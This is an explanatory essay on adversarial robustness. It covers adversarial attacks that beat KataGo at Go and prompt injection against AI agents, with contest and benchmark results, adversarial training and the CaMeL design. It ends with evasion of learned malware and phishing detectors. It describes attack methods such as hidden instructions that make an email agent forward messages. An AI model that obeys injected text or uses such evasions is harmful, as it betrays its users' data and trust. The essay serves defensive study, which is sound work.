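AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose method KataGo extends, picks each move in step 1 by taking the highest value of:

- Q + c · P · √N/(1 + n)

Q is the average estimate for the positions examined after that move, and P is the probability the network gives the move. The search has tried the move n times and reached the position before it N times, and c is a constant. The search begins with the moves the network rates as most probable and gradually tries others, which can reveal that the network was wrong.

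KataGo learns by playing against itself. As Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the network plays better with search than without it, so the games contain better moves than the network would choose alone. The network trains on those moves, which improves it and makes the search stronger too.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a *Nash equilibrium*. In Go, that is a strategy no opponent can beat more than half the time if the players swap colours. Real self-play has no such guarantee. It tends to remove errors that KataGo can exploit in itself, but an error can survive if neither side ever plays into the positions that expose it.

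### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues looked for such errors by training a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned much as KataGo did, with two changes. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

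The attacker's network started random and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. So it first played an early version of KataGo that did no search, and moved to a stronger opponent whenever it won often enough.

Within 20 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor, here Nvidia's V100), the first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

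A new attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, used a completely different strategy from the earlier one. It beat patched KataGo in 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against unpatched KataGo at the same setting, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. A program's *exploitability* is how much better the best possible opponent does against it than against perfect play. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play holds any opponent to 50%, so unpatched KataGo's exploitability was at least 47.3 percentage points out of a possible 50.

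More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only gradually. The attacker won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, although each figure comes from only 50 games. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker itself used 600 visits, and giving it more did not help.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14.0% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that training KataGo took more computation, which reduces the share to 10%. The comparison matters because anyone who uses as much computation as KataGo's developers can train an equally good player and win half the games.

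Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats strong humans. The attacker won by exploiting a particular weakness that other programs shared. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

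People transferred the attack more successfully. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have used the strategy against several more programs.

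### The ring

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows how these games unfold. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, which a human amateur could easily do, but it plays elsewhere. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

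KataGo seems to have learned a rule for judging whether groups are safe that works for nearly every shape except a ring. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the network may count a group's eyes by passing a running total from each stone to its neighbours. The total stops at the far end of an ordinary group, but on a ring it can go round again and include the same eye several times. Groups with two or more eyes almost always survive in the training data, so the network would predict with near certainty that the ring is safe. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the extreme confidence of KataGo's predictions.

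Search can correct a wrong estimate only if it reaches a position that the network judges correctly. If the first such position comes just before the capture, the search has to look ahead almost to the end of the trap. With three plausible moves at each turn, examining every line of play seven or eight moves deep takes about 4,096 visits, and increasing that to ten million adds only seven more moves. Real searches go much deeper along a few favoured lines, but on those lines KataGo and its predicted opponent both play as if there were no danger. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's article about the later experiments, raises the same possibility for some of the newer attacks.

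### Attempts to repair KataGo

Tseng and colleagues tested whether three kinds of defence could withstand a newly trained attacker. The last column of the table below compares the total computation used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the total used to train the program it attacked. Every attacker used 600 visits.

| Program attacked | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computation |
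|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on chosen positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
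| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions with a ring attack under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

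The December 2023 network lost to another ring attack and to a "gift" attack, which uses no ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones. It could not capture one in return, because the rules forbid recreating an earlier position, and an attacker's group that had seemed dead survived. KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. In February 2024 the developers added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's at 512 visits from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained one of the older ring attackers for another 293 GPU-days, and it beat the May network 75% of the time at 4,096 visits.

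The second defence alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, even with modest search. The researchers then trained the attacker once more, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The new ring looked almost the same to people as the earlier ones. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended June 2022 network won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

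The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's was *convolutional*, meaning each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer was more than 70% confident that this design, together with a shortage of ring positions in the training data, was the main cause of the error. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate any two points on the board directly. With 32,768 visits it played about as well as the best professionals. The original attacker, which had never played it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table is so high because the new program took only 563 GPU-days to train, while adapting the old attacker took about 409.

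### Does each repair only move the weakness?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone can always train a new attacker, no matter how many the developers fix.

The retrained attackers' wins support the second possibility, although apart from the gift attack they still mostly involved rings. KataGo had therefore learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle. Wu points out that the outcome of a fight around a ring depends on the size of the ring, the sizes of the eyes, the number of empty points next to each group, and many other factors, which can combine in an enormous number of ways. He thinks people can grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas networks need examples of most of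 the combinations.

The repairs also appear to have made attacks harder. The original attack still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits, while the best later attack on KataGo's main networks won 56% at only 65,536. Wang and colleagues found that retraining their attacker against the defended network took more computation for each gain in win rate, and they thought much more adversarial training might make attacks on KataGo take too much computation to be practical. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against the network from the nine-round defence won 81% of games at 512 visits, but stopped improving with a win rate of 4% at 4,096.

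But KataGo's main networks did not become steadily harder to attack. At 4,096 visits, the successive attackers won 47%, 65% and 75% of games. The last attacker took about a quarter as much additional training as the one before it, and was still improving when the researchers stopped. Better training settings may partly explain its success, so KataGo did not necessarily become weaker. But after a year and a half of repairs, it could still be attacked successfully.

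Those repairs took little computation, however. Between December 2023 and May 2024, KataGo's training took about 8,000 GPU-days. If a few tenths of a percent of that went on games that started from chosen positions, the defence took perhaps 15 to 40 GPU-days, much less than the 293 used for the next attack. Discovering a new attack takes more computation than defending against a known one. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but that building it would require more efficient ways to find attacks.

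A 2025 result suggests that a different design could help more than the vision transformer did. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. They had the original attacker play on from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. This is a large improvement, but the attacker had not adapted to the new network. Training on chosen positions had also worked well against an attacker that had not adapted, and it failed once the attacker had a chance to adapt.

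KataGo has changed a lot since Tseng and colleagues attacked its May 2024 network. The project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them in its main training run in August. One of them is now its highest-rated network. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure resistance to an opponent trained to exploit one of them. In the Go Magic interview published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considered the problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions.

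### Does capability bring robustness?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues concluded from their attack that "capabilities are not enough" and that robustness needs work of its own. KataGo was superhuman by a wide margin and still lost to a bad player, so they saw that developers can't rely on better average performance to improve worst-case performance. After testing the defences, Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications than in Go, where the rules are fixed and the attacker has few options.

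KataGo shows that superhuman skill does not guarantee robustness. In an experiment with its older networks, the attack that beat the strongest network also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier and weaker one. Additional training had therefore made KataGo more vulnerable to this attack.

It is less clear how far KataGo's failure generalizes to other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A program trained by self-play faces only opponents with its own blind spots, so neither side learns to set the trap or avoid it. Some other training methods use a varied population of opponents or aim directly for a Nash equilibrium. One of them has worked for Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go, and may find strategies like the ring attack during training and learn to counter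 them. If self-play caused KataGo's failure, the failure is evidence about that training method more than about capable systems in general.

Capability also helped to some extent, because more search reduced every attacker's win rate. To judge whether it helped enough, Tseng and colleagues used the extra search a program needs to beat a copy of itself as a benchmark. The defended programs needed more extra search than that against the strongest attackers, even though these attackers were much weaker players.

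The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if an ordinarily skilled person who took over at any point, without hindsight, could not consistently do much better. KataGo is not human-robust, since amateurs almost always escape the ring. But this shows only that people avoid KataGo's mistakes, because the attacks they resisted, like the altered photographs, were designed to fool a machine.

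The experiments also used a fixed version of KataGo, which did not change however often it lost. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program update itself while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. KataGo's developers needed only a few months to make it resist the attacks they knew about, so such updates could help a defender who notices the losses. They would not help if even one loss were unacceptable, or if the attacker could practise in private on a copy, as anyone can with an open-source program.

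## Can a language model safely read text written by an attacker?

An opponent in Go can only place stones, and no arrangement of stones can make the program play for the other side, but text can make a language model act for an attacker. Companies now use these models as *agents*, which read email and web pages, run code and spend money for a user. Anyone who can get an agent to read their text can include instructions in that text. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker puts in material a language model reads, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the morning's email, and an instruction in one message might cause the agent to forward all the others to a stranger.

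### One stream of text

Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type part of a command, and the database will run it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Special markers show where each part begins, but no code prevents text in the web page from influencing the output as the developer's rules do. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security group OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that there is no reliable way to enforce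 privileges between these parts. Developers instead train the model on examples until it usually obeys the user and ignores instructions in web pages. The model therefore learns an approximate boundary between instructions and data, which is wrong on some inputs, as any learned approximation is.

The correct answer is also harder to define than in Go. If an email contains "please pay the attached invoice", the right response depends on whether the user asked the agent to pay the day's invoices or to summarise the day's email. No rule based on the sentence alone can determine whether to treat it as an instruction or as data.

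Someone who writes a web page doesn't have to stay close to an original, as the attacker does in most image research, so a certificate that covers only small changes doesn't apply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and an injected message can be much longer. But the attacker is restricted in other ways. In the threat model of *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls some of the material the agent retrieves but can't change the developer's rules, the user's request or the model's weights.

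Refusing to continue is only a partial defence against instructions hidden in text. A chatbot can simply refuse when a user asks for something harmful, but when an attacker hides an instruction in an email, the user's request is legitimate, so the agent has to ignore the instruction and still use the rest of the email. If the agent stops whenever it reads something suspicious, anyone who can email it can also stop it from working.

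### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public test, a three-week contest run by the security firm Gray Swan. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Gray Swan reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

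Laboratories now publish similar figures in *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany new models. Many of these figures come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from strong attacks. The Decoder reported the results for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. The figures for OpenAI's models come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
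|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
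| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% |

Both companies' newer models are about three times as hard to hijack as their predecessors. The table can't be used to rank the two companies, because Gray Swan updates its benchmark and each company chooses which safeguards to switch on. The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, but nearly one in five attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen.

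Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios in which it controlled a web browser. This is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Attackers also don't choose their scenarios at random.

The success rate also depends on the attacker. In the contest, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, while the benchmark's selected attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. OpenAI compared human testers with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built to find weaknesses in its own models. Against the older model GPT-5.1, the testers succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

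The benchmark probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan used on GPT-6 Astra came from contests held in early 2026, before the model's release, so nobody wrote them with Astra in mind. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, people broke every agent tested, but only 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models (Zou, *Current State of AI Agent Security*). Attacks written specifically for Astra could do much better, as adaptive attacks did against image classifiers.

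### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% after 15 attempts, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100. Anthropic called a 1% success rate a meaningful risk in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025).

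Gray Swan found that attackers defeated Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts 63% of the time. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, gives 99% at a success rate of 4.7% per attempt. The likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If 37% of scenarios were immune and each attempt on the rest succeeded 7.5% of the time, the success rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly as Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios could also fit these three numbers, so the fit doesn't show that any scenario is immune.

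If that explanation is right, a particular user can learn little from the average success rate, because some uses of an agent may withstand any number of attempts while others will fail within a few dozen. It also limits how far we can extrapolate the newer results. If all scenarios were equally hard, Astra's 8.5% after 15 attempts would mean 0.6% per attempt and 45% after 100. If difficulty varies, 100 attempts of the same quality would succeed less often. But this calculation doesn't account for an attacker who learns from each failure and makes better attempts.

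Someone stealing money or passwords often doesn't care whose they are, so an attacker may not need to try the same user twice. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which arrive in third-party material. If that rate held for a message sent to a million users' agents, the attacker would hijack about 2,100 of them.

### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Successive models have become more robust, but they also received more training against attacks, so their progress doesn't show the effect of capability alone. Comparing models released together is somewhat better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results for three models of different sizes. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the least capable. On the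 Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 scored 2.0%, slightly better than Fable 5's 2.8%, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes Fable 5 as more capable overall. Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, scored 2.6%. These differences are small, but neither company's figures suggest that the more capable of two contemporary models is safer.

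Some models may appear robust partly because they aren't competent enough to do what the attacker wants. He and colleagues ran two automated attack programs against two small open models. Qwen3-4B completed 62% of ordinary tasks in a standard test, and the better attack program hijacked it on 69% of a separate set of practice tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 40% of the ordinary tasks, and the same program hijacked it on 27% of the practice tasks. The two models differ in many other ways, so incompetence is only a possible explanation for Llama's apparent robustness.

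A more controlled study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe and colleagues, 2024), compared models from the same families across three orders of magnitude in size. Without explicit safety training, the larger models were not consistently more robust. They learned robustness from fewer adversarial examples, but the training took more computation. Spending more computation on an attack steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models. In every model studied, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did, but the trends suggested that this might eventually reverse for large adversarially trained models. The experiments used classification tasks, which are much simpler than an agent's work.

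The evidence for longer reasoning is more encouraging. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that many attacks on two early reasoning models succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, though there were important exceptions. Some attacks almost never succeeded, even though the models had no training against them. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker had no access to the reasoning. When the attacker did have access, longer reasoning made the models less robust. Reasoning wasn't enough to protect Opus 4.6, which used its extended thinking mode in the test where 17.8% of first attempts succeeded.

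### Training on more attacks

Developers harden agents with adversarial training, as they do image classifiers. They run an automated attacker against a model, collect the injections that work, and train the model to ignore them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports that training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack in three of four tests. The experiments come from the PIPETTE paper by He and colleagues.

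They ran their two attack programs on 560 practice tasks and trained each model on what each program found. They used two training methods. In *imitation*, the model learned to repeat the actions it had taken when there was no attack. In *reinforcement learning*, it acted for itself and received a reward of:

- U · (1 − A)

U is 1 if the model completed the user's task, A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's, and each is otherwise 0. He and colleagues then tested the trained models on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. Two of the attacks revised the injection after each failure, making about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

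| Model | Training method | Attacks in the collection | Tasks hijacked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (61.86% before training) | Reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 27.5% | 54.64% |
| | | 7,132 | 47.5% | 60.82% |
| | Imitation | 4,282 | 15.0% | 49.48% |
| | | 7,132 | 12.5% | 53.61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (40.21% before training) | Reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 25.0% | 29.90% |
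| | | 1,783 | 27.5% | 25.77% |
| | Imitation | 1,671 | 15.0% | 15.46% |
| | | 1,783 | 20.0% | 16.49% |

The main result rests mostly on one comparison, in which the larger collection led to 19 hijacked tasks and the smaller one to 11. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks out of 40, and the two collections for Llama were almost the same size. As Zorz notes, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't measure how often attacks succeed in everyday use. The experiment shows that a bigger collection need not give a better defence, but not that adding attacks to a given collection does harm, because the two collections came from different programs.

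He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once an attack program finds a strategy that works, it earns more reward by rewording that strategy than by looking for another. They had a language model estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a collection of strategies explained unfamiliar kinds of attack. For the program that found fewer attacks, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and the other program's score also stopped rising early. Their own system, which gives the attacker extra reward for a successful injection that earlier strategies don't explain, reached 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it.

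Against models trained this way, attacks that kept revising their text succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, and fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. The trained Qwen model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the untrained one, so its robustness did not make it less useful. By contrast, the table shows that imitation made Llama fairly hard to hijack but left it completing fewer than one in six ordinary tasks. The reward formula has a similar flaw, since it gives an agent that gives up the same zero as one that obeys the attacker.

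OpenAI's results show that adversarial training also works on the largest models, and that its benefits are partly specific to the attacks used in training. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type, and its internal tests also used GPT-Red attacks. On those tests, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an eighteenfold drop. On Gray Swan's attacks, most of which people helped write or select, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell only about threefold.

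### Can developers eliminate the problem?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be, because a language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. It advised developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to consider whether a language model suits the task if the remaining risk is too high. Fogel likewise called the problem unsolved at the level of architecture.

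In December 2025, OpenAI also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection, which it compared to scams and social engineering. Newer results look more encouraging in practice. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers Opus 5 nearly immune to prompt injection in its own software, and OpenAI says Astra has saturated one of its internal tests, with 99.99% of attacks failing. That test covers users who try to override the developer's rules.

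These positions are compatible. The security agency says that no mechanism guarantees the boundary between instructions and data, while the laboratories report measured failure rates, which can fall a long way without such a mechanism. None of this proves that a model could never learn the boundary perfectly, but nobody could check that one had, because nobody can write down the target function.

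### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Developers who can't rule out a successful injection can still limit the harm. An agent has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can tell such an agent to find private data and send it out. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these properties in any session without human approval. For instance, an agent that reads the web and sends messages would have no access to private files.

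Fogel considers such rules useful for limiting damage but not a complete defence, and Poireault reports him as saying that attacks have worked with only two of the properties. An agent that can't send anything out could still delete files. Fogel also warned about reusing controls designed for human operators. A list of approved commands, for example, restricts what an agent can do without checking whose instructions led to the command. Such lists have sometimes made an attack easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already approved.

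Another common safeguard is to have the agent ask the user for approval. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to do this, such as before a purchase. In difficult workplace tests with many ambiguous instructions, the policy reduced the share of tasks with unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. But the policy is text that the model has to follow, so whether the agent asks still depends on the model, which is what an injection attacks.

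CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, moves that decision into ordinary code. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document that he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document, but other people can edit them. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

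1. A planning model reads the user's request and a list of available tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract Bob's address, extract the document's name, fetch the document and send it to the address.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs this program one line at a time. The planning model never sees the notes.
3. When the program has to extract something from the notes, a second model reads them. This model has no tools. It can only return a value of the type the program asked for, such as an email address.
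4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
5. When the program computes one value from others, the interpreter combines their labels. The new value has all the sources of the old ones, and only people who may read every one of them may read the result.
6. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which is also ordinary code. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

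Suppose the notes contain an attacker's instruction to delete all the user's files. The second model may be fooled, but it can only return an address, and the program contains no step that deletes files. A subtler attacker might get the second model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then try to send the document there, but the interpreter would stop because the owner of that address isn't one of the document's permitted readers.

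In 2023, Willison proposed separating the model that has tools from the model that reads untrusted text. That separation protects the sequence of actions but not the values they use, such as the address. CaMeL's main addition to this design is the labels.

If CaMeL's interpreter and policies are correct, untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, and no action can break a policy. This guarantee holds for any text an attacker writes and any number of attempts, because it doesn't depend on either model resisting an attack.

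CaMeL makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, the set of everyday agent tasks from which He and colleagues also drew their tests, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Its design makes some of the lost tasks impossible. For example, if a user asks the agent to open a to-do list and carry out whatever is on it, the actions depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to see.

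The guarantee also leaves several kinds of attack open:

- An attacker can still falsify content. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the second model writes it, and the page may get it to write something false.
- Somebody has to write the policies. One that is too loose permits harm, and one that is too strict asks for approval so often that users may stop reading the requests.
- If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request itself, the planning model will read it.
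- Information can leak indirectly. If a program repeats a visible action once for each item in a private list, an observer who counts the repetitions learns the length of the list.

Simpler designs protect narrower tasks. To add up a thousand invoices from different suppliers, a developer can have a separate copy of the model read each one and return only a number, then add the numbers with ordinary code. A supplier can falsify the figure for its own invoice but can't affect anyone else's. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) collects several designs of this sort. They all follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

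The principle is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because each click depends on what the previous one brought up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by having the planning model write a program in advance with a branch for each situation it expects. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones. The screen's contents still determine which branch the program takes, so an attacker who controls the screen can influence which of the planned actions the agent takes.

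## When is machine learning an appropriate tool against an intelligent opponent?

CaMeL leaves the final decision to ordinary code, but for many security tasks nobody can write that code. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can recognise every possible computer virus without raising false alarms. So for decades companies have used learned detectors against spam, malware, fraud and network intruders, knowing that opponents would try to evade them.

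### Learned detectors in practice

Machine learning suits spam filtering well because examples are plentiful, users supply new ones by pressing a button, and a message that slips through usually wastes a few seconds of its recipient's time. Phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords, are nearly as common. Miao (2023) reports that the learned detection system in Google's Chrome browser produced over 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. A page must get past two classifiers to avoid a warning, and a trick that had worked on an earlier version still worked on one of them.

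Detecting network intrusions is much harder. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why researchers had published so many learned intrusion detectors while network operators used hardly any. Most systems in use looked for signatures of known attacks. The learned ones typically flagged unusual traffic, but ordinary traffic varies so much that most unusual events are harmless. Good training data was scarce, and when an alarm reports only that something is abnormal, the operator still has to work out what to do about it.

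When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise so many false alarms that checking them is expensive. Suppose a network handles ten million connections a day, ten of which are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless connections. The detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 100 full-time analysts. By contrast, if half of all email is spam, a filter with the same error rates is right about 99.9% of the messages it flags.

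Sommer and Paxson considered deliberate evasion a smaller practical problem than these, because it takes effort, time and expertise. But some learned systems have proved easy to evade. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. In one, researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance and found text that it associated with trusted programs. Adding this text to malware made Cylance classify the malware as harmless. In another, criminals used stolen photographs and AI-generated video to fool a face recognition system at a Chinese government tax office. They submitted fraudulent invoices in other people's names and obtained $77 million.

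Gmail's malware scanner shows how one weak model can undermine a larger system. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies each file's type and then chooses a scanner for it. To identify the type, Gmail relies partly on Magika, a neural network that Google has published. With Magika, Google sends 11% more files to its specialised document scanners, but Magika's developers did not design it to withstand attacks.

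Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, looked for bytes they could change without damaging a file, such as those in comments, and used the slope of Magika's loss to choose among them. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files. With Google's permission, the researchers then emailed themselves a malicious PDF, and Gmail delivered it. They first had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's answer.

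### What real attackers do

There is little evidence that criminals use methods like these. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose machine-learning phishing detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

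This evidence would not include a well-computed attack, because the detector would classify the page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would never appear among the uncertain ones. An incident database also contains only failures that somebody noticed. In these data, simple tricks often work, so most attackers have little reason to try anything harder.

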